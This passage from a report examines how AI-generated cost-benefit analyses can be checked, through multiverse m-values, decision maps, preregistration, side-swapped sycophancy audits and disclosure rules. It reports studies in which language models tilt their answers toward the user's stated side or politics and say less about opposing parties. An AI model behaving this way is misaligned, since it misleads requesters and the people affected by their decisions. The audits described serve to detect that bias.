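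### How unusual a reported result is

Miao and colleagues propose a number for this comparison, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"). The more familiar p-value describes how a result could vary if the data were different and the analysis stayed the same. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. If *t*₀ is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones,

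$$m = 2 \times \min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

An m-value near 1 means the reported result is in the middle of the range, and an m-value near 0 means it is at one end. If researchers picked their analyses at random from the acceptable ones, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05.

In the first list of valve specifications, the headline figure is the highest of 32 results, so its m-value is 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06. In the second list, ten specifications give at least $9.5 million, so the same headline figure has an m-value of about 0.63. An m-value therefore means little unless its author states which alternatives it covers.

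Miao and colleagues generate the alternatives with AI agents, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model first writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of one with no stated belief. Several agents then work from each description and log every specification they try, including those they would not have reported. A model from another company rejects specifications with major errors, and the rest form the reference set. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the agents produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed this check. The whole set cost about $100.

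The results in the set ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error of a single analysis. On this question, the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the survey's limited sample did.

Miao and colleagues then compared the reference set with 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported. Of the human specifications, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the reference set and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' were in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

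They consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but human teams may simply vary more than agents do. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, and some of these could have produced extreme results even if nobody selected them for those results.

The reference set also depends on the reviewer that decides which specifications are acceptable. In a sample of 40 reported analyses, the AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 28. Two reviewers approving analyses at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 25 (calculated from the published figures). On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI scored 0.52 against the human majority, while the human reviewers scored 0.30 with one another. The AI may therefore be no worse a referee than a person, but both apply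 a loose standard of what is acceptable.

A reviewer model from another company reduces the risk of shared blind spots but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If the analysts and the reviewer all overlook the same problem, every analysis in the reference set will contain it, and a flawed result will look typical.

### Decisions missing from the list

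A fixed list of decisions can miss an important one. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice. Bertran and colleagues let their agents work freely and sorted the decisions into a fixed list afterward. About a third of the 1,120 items they extracted from one group of analyses didn't fit the list, and one decision that didn't fit changed a conclusion.

ForkSCOPE, the system that Balaji and colleagues built, derives the list from the programs and write-ups of many analyses of one question, in this case 204 by AI and 19 by human teams on red cards in soccer. Language models extract each decision from the code, merge different descriptions of the same action, and group competing options into "forks". Two options belong to the same fork if a competent analyst couldn't do both in the same program. A person settles the cases that the models can't.

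The resulting map shows 777 options at 317 decision points, with links back to the code. Balaji and colleagues call 17 of these points pivotal because at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and those analyses were split over which option to choose. Of the most frequently reached decision points, 60% had no counterpart in the earlier fixed list. The decision most closely associated with the verdict was how to calculate the margin of error, which few readers of a policy report would think to ask about.

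The map also shows that the written reports revealed only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and about 53% of those in the human teams' code, so even a careful reader of a report can miss many of them.

ForkSCOPE's own output varies too. Repeated runs on identical input produced between 281 and 317 forks, although a complete rebuild recovered all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached. The pivotal forks predicted only about a quarter of the variation in the AI analysts' verdicts. The system can find an alternative only if at least one analyst chose it, so yearly inspections at the depots wouldn't appear on any map if nobody had considered them.

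### Committing before the model exists

Preregistration means publishing the method before the data exist. It is meant to prevent researchers from searching for a favorable result, so that others don't have to reconstruct the search afterward. It gives less protection when a language model supplies the data, because a researcher can privately try a hundred wordings of a prompt and then register the one that produced the result they wanted.

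Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register their analysis for an unreleased model. The researcher uses current models to settle the wording, settings and calculation, publishes them with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the analysis on the first that qualifies. With the four companies in their study, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether false findings carry over from one model to the next, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among scientific reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days of food diaries had fewer calories, where the later day was lower only about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of wording and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false finding, the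 next model failed to repeat it in 17 of 23 cases in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In their own preregistered experiment, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared on the next model.

The threshold for a false finding was low. In the diary task, a model only had to pick the later day in 53 of 100 pairs, which coin tosses would do about 31% of the time. The 27% of false findings that survived is therefore roughly what luck alone would produce. This is a good result for the protocol because it means searching on the old model gave the researcher almost no advantage on the new one.

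Waiting for a better model wouldn't remove the need to commit to a method, because four of the six models released after the preregistration still produced a false finding with at least one of the 11 combinations.

Requesters could use the same protocol when they ask a model for the yearly risk of a leak or the hours a company needs to comply with a privacy rule. It would stop them from rewording the question until the number suits them. It wouldn't correct an error that the next model shares, such as an estimate that is too high because the prompt tells every model to answer as a compliance officer. A requester could also register many versions privately and reveal only one, unless the registry publishes them all.

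### The same request from the other side

Comparing a model's answers to two requests that differ only in one cue, such as the side the requester is on, can reveal sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) makes this comparison using opposite stances.

For the valve rule, an auditor would submit the same request in separate chats, once as residents near the depots and once as the depots' owners, changing only who is asking. The auditor would then compare the analyses' formulas, options, inputs and omitted effects. Because answers also vary by chance, each version needs several runs. A difference between the two sides suggests that the asker's identity affected the analysis only if it is larger than the differences among runs for the same side.

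Omissions deserve particular attention. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that in conversations about personal conflicts, a sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often than a non-sycophantic one. A model writing for the depots' owners might similarly say little about the neighbors.

No published study appears to have run this test on complete cost-benefit analyses. The closest is Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 60 disputes, for example between roommates or co-workers, and always gave the model both sides' accounts. They changed only which account was labeled "my side" and which came first, for a total of 240 requests. Both models, GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B, favored the user on average. For GPT-4.1, the average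 shift was equivalent to multiplying the odds of siding with a given party by about 11,000. But in a minority of disputes GPT-4.1 leaned against the user, so an average can hide errors in both directions.

Telling the models to be fair didn't solve the problem. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. Replacing "my side" and "their side" with "Person D" and "Person Q" removed the cue about which side was the user's. Leaving the requester's side out of the request is therefore safer than asking the model to ignore it. Both models are old by current standards, and they had to answer in one word, so the test couldn't show the subtler bias that a long analysis allows.

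An anonymous request isn't necessarily neutral, though. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models the same survey questions with and without a sentence giving the user's politics. Without that sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the 500 most partisan questions. The share rose to between 85% and 93% when the user was described as a progressive Democrat and fell to between 14% and 43% when the user was described as a conservative Republican. When they asked what answer the anonymous user wanted, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

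The shift may be lopsided partly because answers that already lean left can't move much further left. Either way, an auditor can't assume that the anonymous version is correct or that the truth lies halfway between the other two.

Two changes would make the test more informative. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses four versions of each request, giving the user's identity, the user's opinion, both or neither. An auditor could use this design to learn whether a model reacts to "I represent the depots" or to "I think the rule is wasteful". The auditor should also repeat the whole conversation, not only the opening request. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), when users asked models directly for an opinion, the models sided with them 22% of the time at first and 71% after several turns.

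Real opponents are still necessary. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI-written feedback on proposed US rules, found that telling a model to write as a particular group changed its stance but didn't make it reproduce the group's actual claims. The depots' owners may know something about the valves that no model would include when writing on their behalf.

### Language models as judges of a debate

In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes having the real opponents in a policy dispute argue in front of a language model. He says that conventional wisdom on policy often conflicts with details that experts know, and that people dismiss as biased the experts who point this out. Language models usually repeat the conventional view, but their training also covers most of the details, and they can identify a conflict when somebody points it out.

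In Hanson's draft procedure, two debaters agree on a claim and a model to judge it. All three each write a short opening position, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources, and the model replies with its own analysis and an updated position. After three rounds, the model's last position is the verdict.

One commenter objected that models are too easy to manipulate, so the debate would become a contest of "magic phrases". Another wrote that all sides already accuse language models of bias and that nobody can trace how a model reached its verdict. A model might also favor whichever side argued last, although a shared deadline with sealed submissions would prevent that.

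Hanson also suggests training the judge on a framework that both debaters accept, such as economic efficiency. This would simplify the debate, but in many disputes the framework is the main disagreement. Training the judge on economic efficiency would rule out in advance the objection that willingness to pay is the wrong measure of what a life is worth.

The evidence that debate helps AI judges comes from easier cases than policy disputes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate between stronger models improved a weaker model's judgments in three of five pairings, on programming and logic tasks whose answers a program could check. Answers in a policy dispute can't be checked this way. Judges may also disagree with each other. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, pairs of AI judges disagreed on about 10% to 22% of the conversations they both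 judged. Anyone who tries Hanson's procedure should therefore use several judges and publish all their verdicts.

### When there is no dataset

A cost-benefit model may have no dataset to limit how widely its results vary, so the spread depends on the ranges someone chose. The closest existing tool is the system described in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026). For questions such as whether to fear death, it lists the framings, assumptions and values that separate the defensible answers, and the user can change one and see what answer follows. Fifteen people tried it on philosophy, poetry and guidelines for AI behavior, but not on policy.

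In a multiverse analysis of a cost-benefit model, each side of the dispute should nominate options and give a source or reason for each before anyone calculates a result. Otherwise, the side that writes the list can choose options that produce either 1 pass in 32 specifications or 17. The list should include alternative measures and formulas, and disputed effects, as well as different numbers. For effects without a price, the analyst can report the break-even value in each specification.

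Analysts also have to exclude combinations of assumptions that contradict each other, such as a 7% discount rate and a value of a life-year that was derived with a 3% rate.

A rule that passes in 17 of 32 specifications doesn't have a 53% chance of being worthwhile, because the options aren't equally plausible and adding a third discount rate would change the share. It is more useful to see which choices affect the result most. In the second valve list, the rule passes in 13 of 16 specifications when a life is valued at $14.2 million, but in only 4 of 16 at $10 million. The lifetime of the valves matters less, with 10 passes of 16 at 20 years and 7 of 16 at 15 years. Agreeing on the value of a life would therefore settle more of this dispute than better maintenance records would.

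Calculating an m-value for a cost-benefit analysis would require a reference set of complete models. AI agents could build these models given only the question, with some agents assigned to each side and some to neither, and log every version. The immigration set cost only about $100, so deciding which models are acceptable would probably be harder than paying for them. Reviewers often disagreed even about analyses based on data.

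## Disclosure, agencies and courts as checks

Most tests of an analysis require its inputs, formula or prompts, which a private requester can keep secret. An American agency that issues a regulation has less freedom to withhold them, because the White House, the public and the courts can each demand an explanation of its numbers.

### Who can demand an explanation

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The White House budget office tells them how to do this in Circular A-4. The 2003 version of the circular has been reinstated and is now in force.

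Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports updating the guidance, with some caveats. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, relays an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that rules on taxes and benefits should be exempt from the duty.

The budget office also reviews draft rules before agencies publish them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) extends this review to regulators that earlier presidents had left largely independent. The reviewers work for the same president as the agency, so they have little reason to object to a number that supports the president's policy.

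Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. Ascher explains in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that the act has long required agencies to disclose the "assumptions and data" behind a proposal. An agency that used a computer model must also explain the model's assumptions and methods.

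Anyone affected by the final rule can then sue. Courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary and capricious", for example when the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Lack of data is a weak defense for an agency that hasn't estimated a rule's costs. According to The Regulatory Review, when the Securities and Exchange Commission said it had no reliable basis for estimating what a rule would cost mutual funds, a federal appeals court told it to make the best estimate it could.

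If a regulator adopted the valve rule based on a 2% yearly risk, the depots' owners could ask where the 2% came from, and a court could strike the rule down if the regulator never answered. But the court would normally ask only whether the answer was reasonable, without working out whether the true risk was 1%.

### When AI supplied part of the analysis

American law hasn't settled what an agency must disclose when AI produced part of an analysis. Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and the 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Readers can't tell from an inventory which numbers in a particular rule came from an AI tool.

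Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that the duty to explain computer models already covers language models. An agency would then have to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the answers and why it considers them reliable. Their argument seems right if the model supplied the 2%, because that number affects the result as an engineering model's output would. It is less convincing if the model only shortened some sentences. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and expect future lawsuits or legislation to settle which uses the duty covers.

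They also doubt that a quick human check would be enough. DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal to remove a regulation. In their view, an agency that merely approves a model's choice has not done the reasoning the law requires.

An explanation may also be of little use. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) warns that the reasons a model gives for an answer may not be the ones that produced it, and that vendors' contracts often keep training data secret. That is a serious problem when an agency uses a model to rank people or drugs. A cost-benefit analysis is easier to check, because a judge can ask for evidence that the valves last 20 years without knowing why the model chose that figure. Omissions are still hard to catch this way.

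No court appears to have ruled on an AI-written cost-benefit analysis. In the closest case, Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled in May 2026 against DOGE's cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants. DOGE had used ChatGPT to decide which projects promoted diversity, equity and inclusion without telling it how DOGE defined the term, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a law firm's summary, adds that the screening relied on terms such as "history" and "culture".

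The missing definition was a hidden assumption, and the judge learned of it from the sworn testimony of two DOGE members. But CBS News reports that she ruled against the government because the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection rights and DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Those grounds would also apply if people had sorted the grants by hand, so the ruling doesn't settle what an agency must say about an AI-generated number.

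Australia's rules leave a similar gap. Since 2024, its federal policy on AI has required most agencies to name a responsible official and publish a statement about how they use AI. These statements describe an agency's general practice, so readers could not use them to identify which inputs in a particular analysis came from a model. The policy also gives outsiders no right to a reply, whereas in the United States a court may strike down an agency's rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models have already greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, which leaves them less time to examine an agency's calculations.

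### What useful disclosure would contain

A note that AI helped with an analysis doesn't allow anyone to check it. A reader would need the following.

| What the requester publishes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full prompts, including standing instructions and any assigned role | See which options, effects and baseline the request covered, and submit it again from the other side |
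| The model's exact version, its settings and its tools | Repeat the request on the same system |
| Every run, including those the requester discarded | See whether the published result is typical or the most favorable of fifty |
| The calculation file | Recompute the total and change one input at a time |
| The source of each input | Separate published figures from those the model supplied, and check both |

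The record of runs is the hardest to obtain. An agency can automatically log every run on its own system, but it can't log what an employee tried on a private account or what a consultant tried before signing the contract. A signed statement that there were no other runs would at least make someone responsible if it were false. The outputs need to be saved too, because a model's answers vary by chance and developers eventually retire old versions.

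Current proposals cover only part of this list. Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, asked the federal personnel office eleven questions about a proposed rule on civil servants. It requested the prompts, the outputs and the checks staff had made, but not specifically the calculation file or the source of each input. Ascher thinks an agency must probably give a reasoned reply to such a comment, though the agency could still refuse to disclose anything in that reply.

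Caputo proposes that agencies add a "Model and System Dossier" to the public record of a rule. It would describe what the AI system is for, where its data came from, how well it performed in tests, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. If an update significantly changed the system's results, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. The dossier would help readers judge whether a model is generally good at estimating failure rates. It would not show that an official had discarded nineteen other valve analyses, so readers would also need the record of runs.

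*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* advises agencies against using a model's output when checking it would take as much work as doing the analysis without AI. By that test, an agency can reasonably use a model to look up the official value of a statistical life, which takes a minute to confirm. A list of every effect of a rule is much harder to check for completeness.

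### The CRAFT principles

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) offers general guidance for policymakers in any country. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Control means that officials decide what to use a model for, choose the model and the data deliberately, and remain able to do the work without it. Rigour means treating every output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources and expert judgment. Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision a model contributed to. Fairness means looking for people and views the model has underrepresented and consulting other sources about them. Transparency means that officials state where and how they used the model, with more detail when it contributed to the substance than when it only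 improved the wording.

Fourie and colleagues argue that officials should disclose their use of AI because people can accept a policy as legitimate only if they can find out how it was made. They don't base this duty on plagiarism, because plagiarism means taking another person's work and, they argue, there is no such person behind a model's output.

The principles are voluntary and don't mention discarded runs. An official could satisfy most of them by verifying every input of the most favorable valve analysis, signing it and disclosing that a model had helped, without mentioning the other analyses. Fourie and colleagues' own disclosure shows how general such a statement can be. They report that a model helped collect and synthesize sources, criticized parts of the text, drafted the summary table and helped with the final editing, but they don't name the model or give any prompts. That seems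 sufficient for a short paper of principles, since readers can judge the argument for themselves, but it would not be enough for a calculation.

### Easier inspection or better-looking justifications

Caputo, a law professor, argues that AI could make government reasoning much easier to inspect. Regulating complex technology takes experts, whose work judges, legislators and voters often can't follow. So courts now mainly check whether agencies followed the right procedure, which has increased the paperwork. In one recent case, an agency took three years to change a single number, the limit for fine-particle pollution. It had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

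Older technologies, such as punch cards, produced more records, but people still had to read them. Caputo's strongest point is that AI can do some of that reading. A judge, a congressional aide or a neighbor of the gas depots could ask a model which assumptions a conclusion depends on and get an answer within minutes. Courts could then give more deference to agencies that had properly audited their AI tools.

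Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, answers in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that officials' incentives are the bigger problem. He argues that agencies mostly make their decisions before the formal process begins. He writes that Caputo's proposal assumes that "the reasoning an agency displays formally is the reasoning it actually used". If it isn't, AI will help the agency write a more polished defense of a decision it has already made.

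Broughel also expects public comments to become less useful. A detailed technical comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer, so it was a sign that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. Now AI lets anyone produce one without either. Agencies may start to discount all such comments, which would give knowledgeable people less reason to write. Fake comments were a problem before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated.

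Caputo concedes in a short reply that more capable agencies won't necessarily be more accountable and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he expects Congress, courts and the public to use AI to examine agencies, which would give agencies a reason to be honest. In his article, he also warns that an agency could build a chatbot that emphasizes a rule's benefits and plays down its costs. He would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them.

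Experiments support parts of both cases. When a prompt asked Claude Code to support a hypothesis, its verdicts changed but its estimates hardly did. Broughel worries about this kind of justification on demand. In Caputo's favor, ForkSCOPE used language models to find hundreds of decisions in analysts' programs, many of them never mentioned in the written reports. It could do this only because it had the programs. Laws that make agencies publish their calculation files and runs therefore strengthen Caputo's case and weaken Broughel's.

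Broughel's point about hidden motives also matters less for calculations than for most official reasoning. Economists found the wrong value in the tariff formula without knowing why anyone had chosen it.

### What critics found in a human analysis

The dispute over US vehicle emissions limits shows what outside scrutiny can achieve without AI. On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed all federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. There is no evidence that AI wrote the economic analysis behind the repeal.

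EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the repeal would save $1.3 trillion. The Regulatory Review's *EPA’s Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) points out that EPA's own analysis also contains almost $1.5 trillion in costs. NRDC's *The EPA Uses Funny Math to Justify Its Repeal*, by an environmental group that opposes the repeal, gives the parts. Vehicle technology would cost $1,090 billion less and charging and other infrastructure $200 billion less, while drivers and others would pay $1,470 billion more for fuel, maintenance, insurance and other items:

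$$1{,}090 + 200 - 1{,}470 = -180 \text{ billion dollars}$$

The $1.3 trillion is total savings before costs. The $180 billion loss comes from one of four main scenarios, and the other three show a net gain.

In December, Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reported a re-analysis that corrected EPA's assumptions and accounting errors, turning the projected net benefit into a net loss of $670 billion. The journal article *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback* also finds that correcting the errors would overturn the justification for the repeal. It attributes two decades of tightening and loosening standards, each change supported by a cost-benefit analysis, to selective assumptions rather than new evidence.

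Separate critiques show which choices could reverse the result, including how many years of fuel costs to count. According to the Niskanen Center's *EPA’s deregulatory claim doesn’t survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, counting only the first two and a half years turns the $180 billion loss into a $790 billion gain. EPA defends this cutoff on the grounds that buyers pay only a little extra for an efficient car, which it takes as a sign that they have already allowed for fuel costs. This argument has some force, because a driver may have to give up engine power to save fuel, but the owner still pays for fuel in the later years. Niskanen adds that the study behind the argument found a gain of $83 billion from stricter standards, even after counting higher prices and weaker performance.

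EPA also chose to leave the value of cleaner air and a more stable climate out of the total. Resources' *Losing the Endangerment Finding* includes these effects and counts the fuel savings in full. It finds that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks alone would cost at least $700 billion through 2050. This is close to the $670 billion, but the agreement is only modest extra evidence because analysts who correct the same two omissions are likely to get similar totals.

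The critics disagree about EPA's lower oil-price projections. NRDC calls them arbitrary, while Resources considers updating such assumptions standard practice. Cheaper fuel makes the repeal look better because drivers would pay less for the extra fuel their cars use.

EPA's case for the repeal is mainly legal. According to Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA's Claim*, which disputes that case, EPA says Congress never authorized it to address global climate change through these standards. EPA also considers the effect of American vehicles on the climate to be minimal. The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2025) makes an economic version of this argument, saying that even the largest possible cut in American vehicle emissions would be too small to show up in global climate data, while higher car prices hurt poorer households most. However,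 an effect too small to measure in global temperature can still be valuable when added up over billions of people, just as cutting each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 saves, on average, one life for every 100,000 people.

If the courts accept that EPA has no authority, the repeal will stand regardless of its net benefits. The re-analysis also appeared almost ten months after the repeal. Opponents have separately asked EPA to take comments on methods and inputs that it relied on in the final rule after public comment had closed. Still, critics could find the $180 billion loss only because EPA had published the table containing it.

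### Numbers from outside government

Think tanks, campaigners and commentators have none of these duties. They can publish a headline number without its inputs and ignore questions about it. Their disclosure requirements depend on where they publish.

Scientific journals generally require the most disclosure. Since 2023, *Science* has asked authors who used AI to give the full prompt, the tool and its version, and leading economics journals require data and programs for published results. Neither requirement covers analyses that authors ran and discarded. The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 to treat AI output as unvetted source material, so they must check a number but don't have to publish how it was produced. Platforms have mostly focused on fake pictures and recordings. Since 2024, YouTube has asked people to label realistic synthetic video, but this rule doesn't apply to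 the assumptions in a spreadsheet.

The stricter rules apply to an outside number once an agency relies on it. If a regulator took the 2% leak risk from a lobby's AI-written report, it would have to answer comments about the figure and defend it in court. The lobby could still keep its prompts and other runs secret, so the regulator might be unable to explain where the 2% came from.
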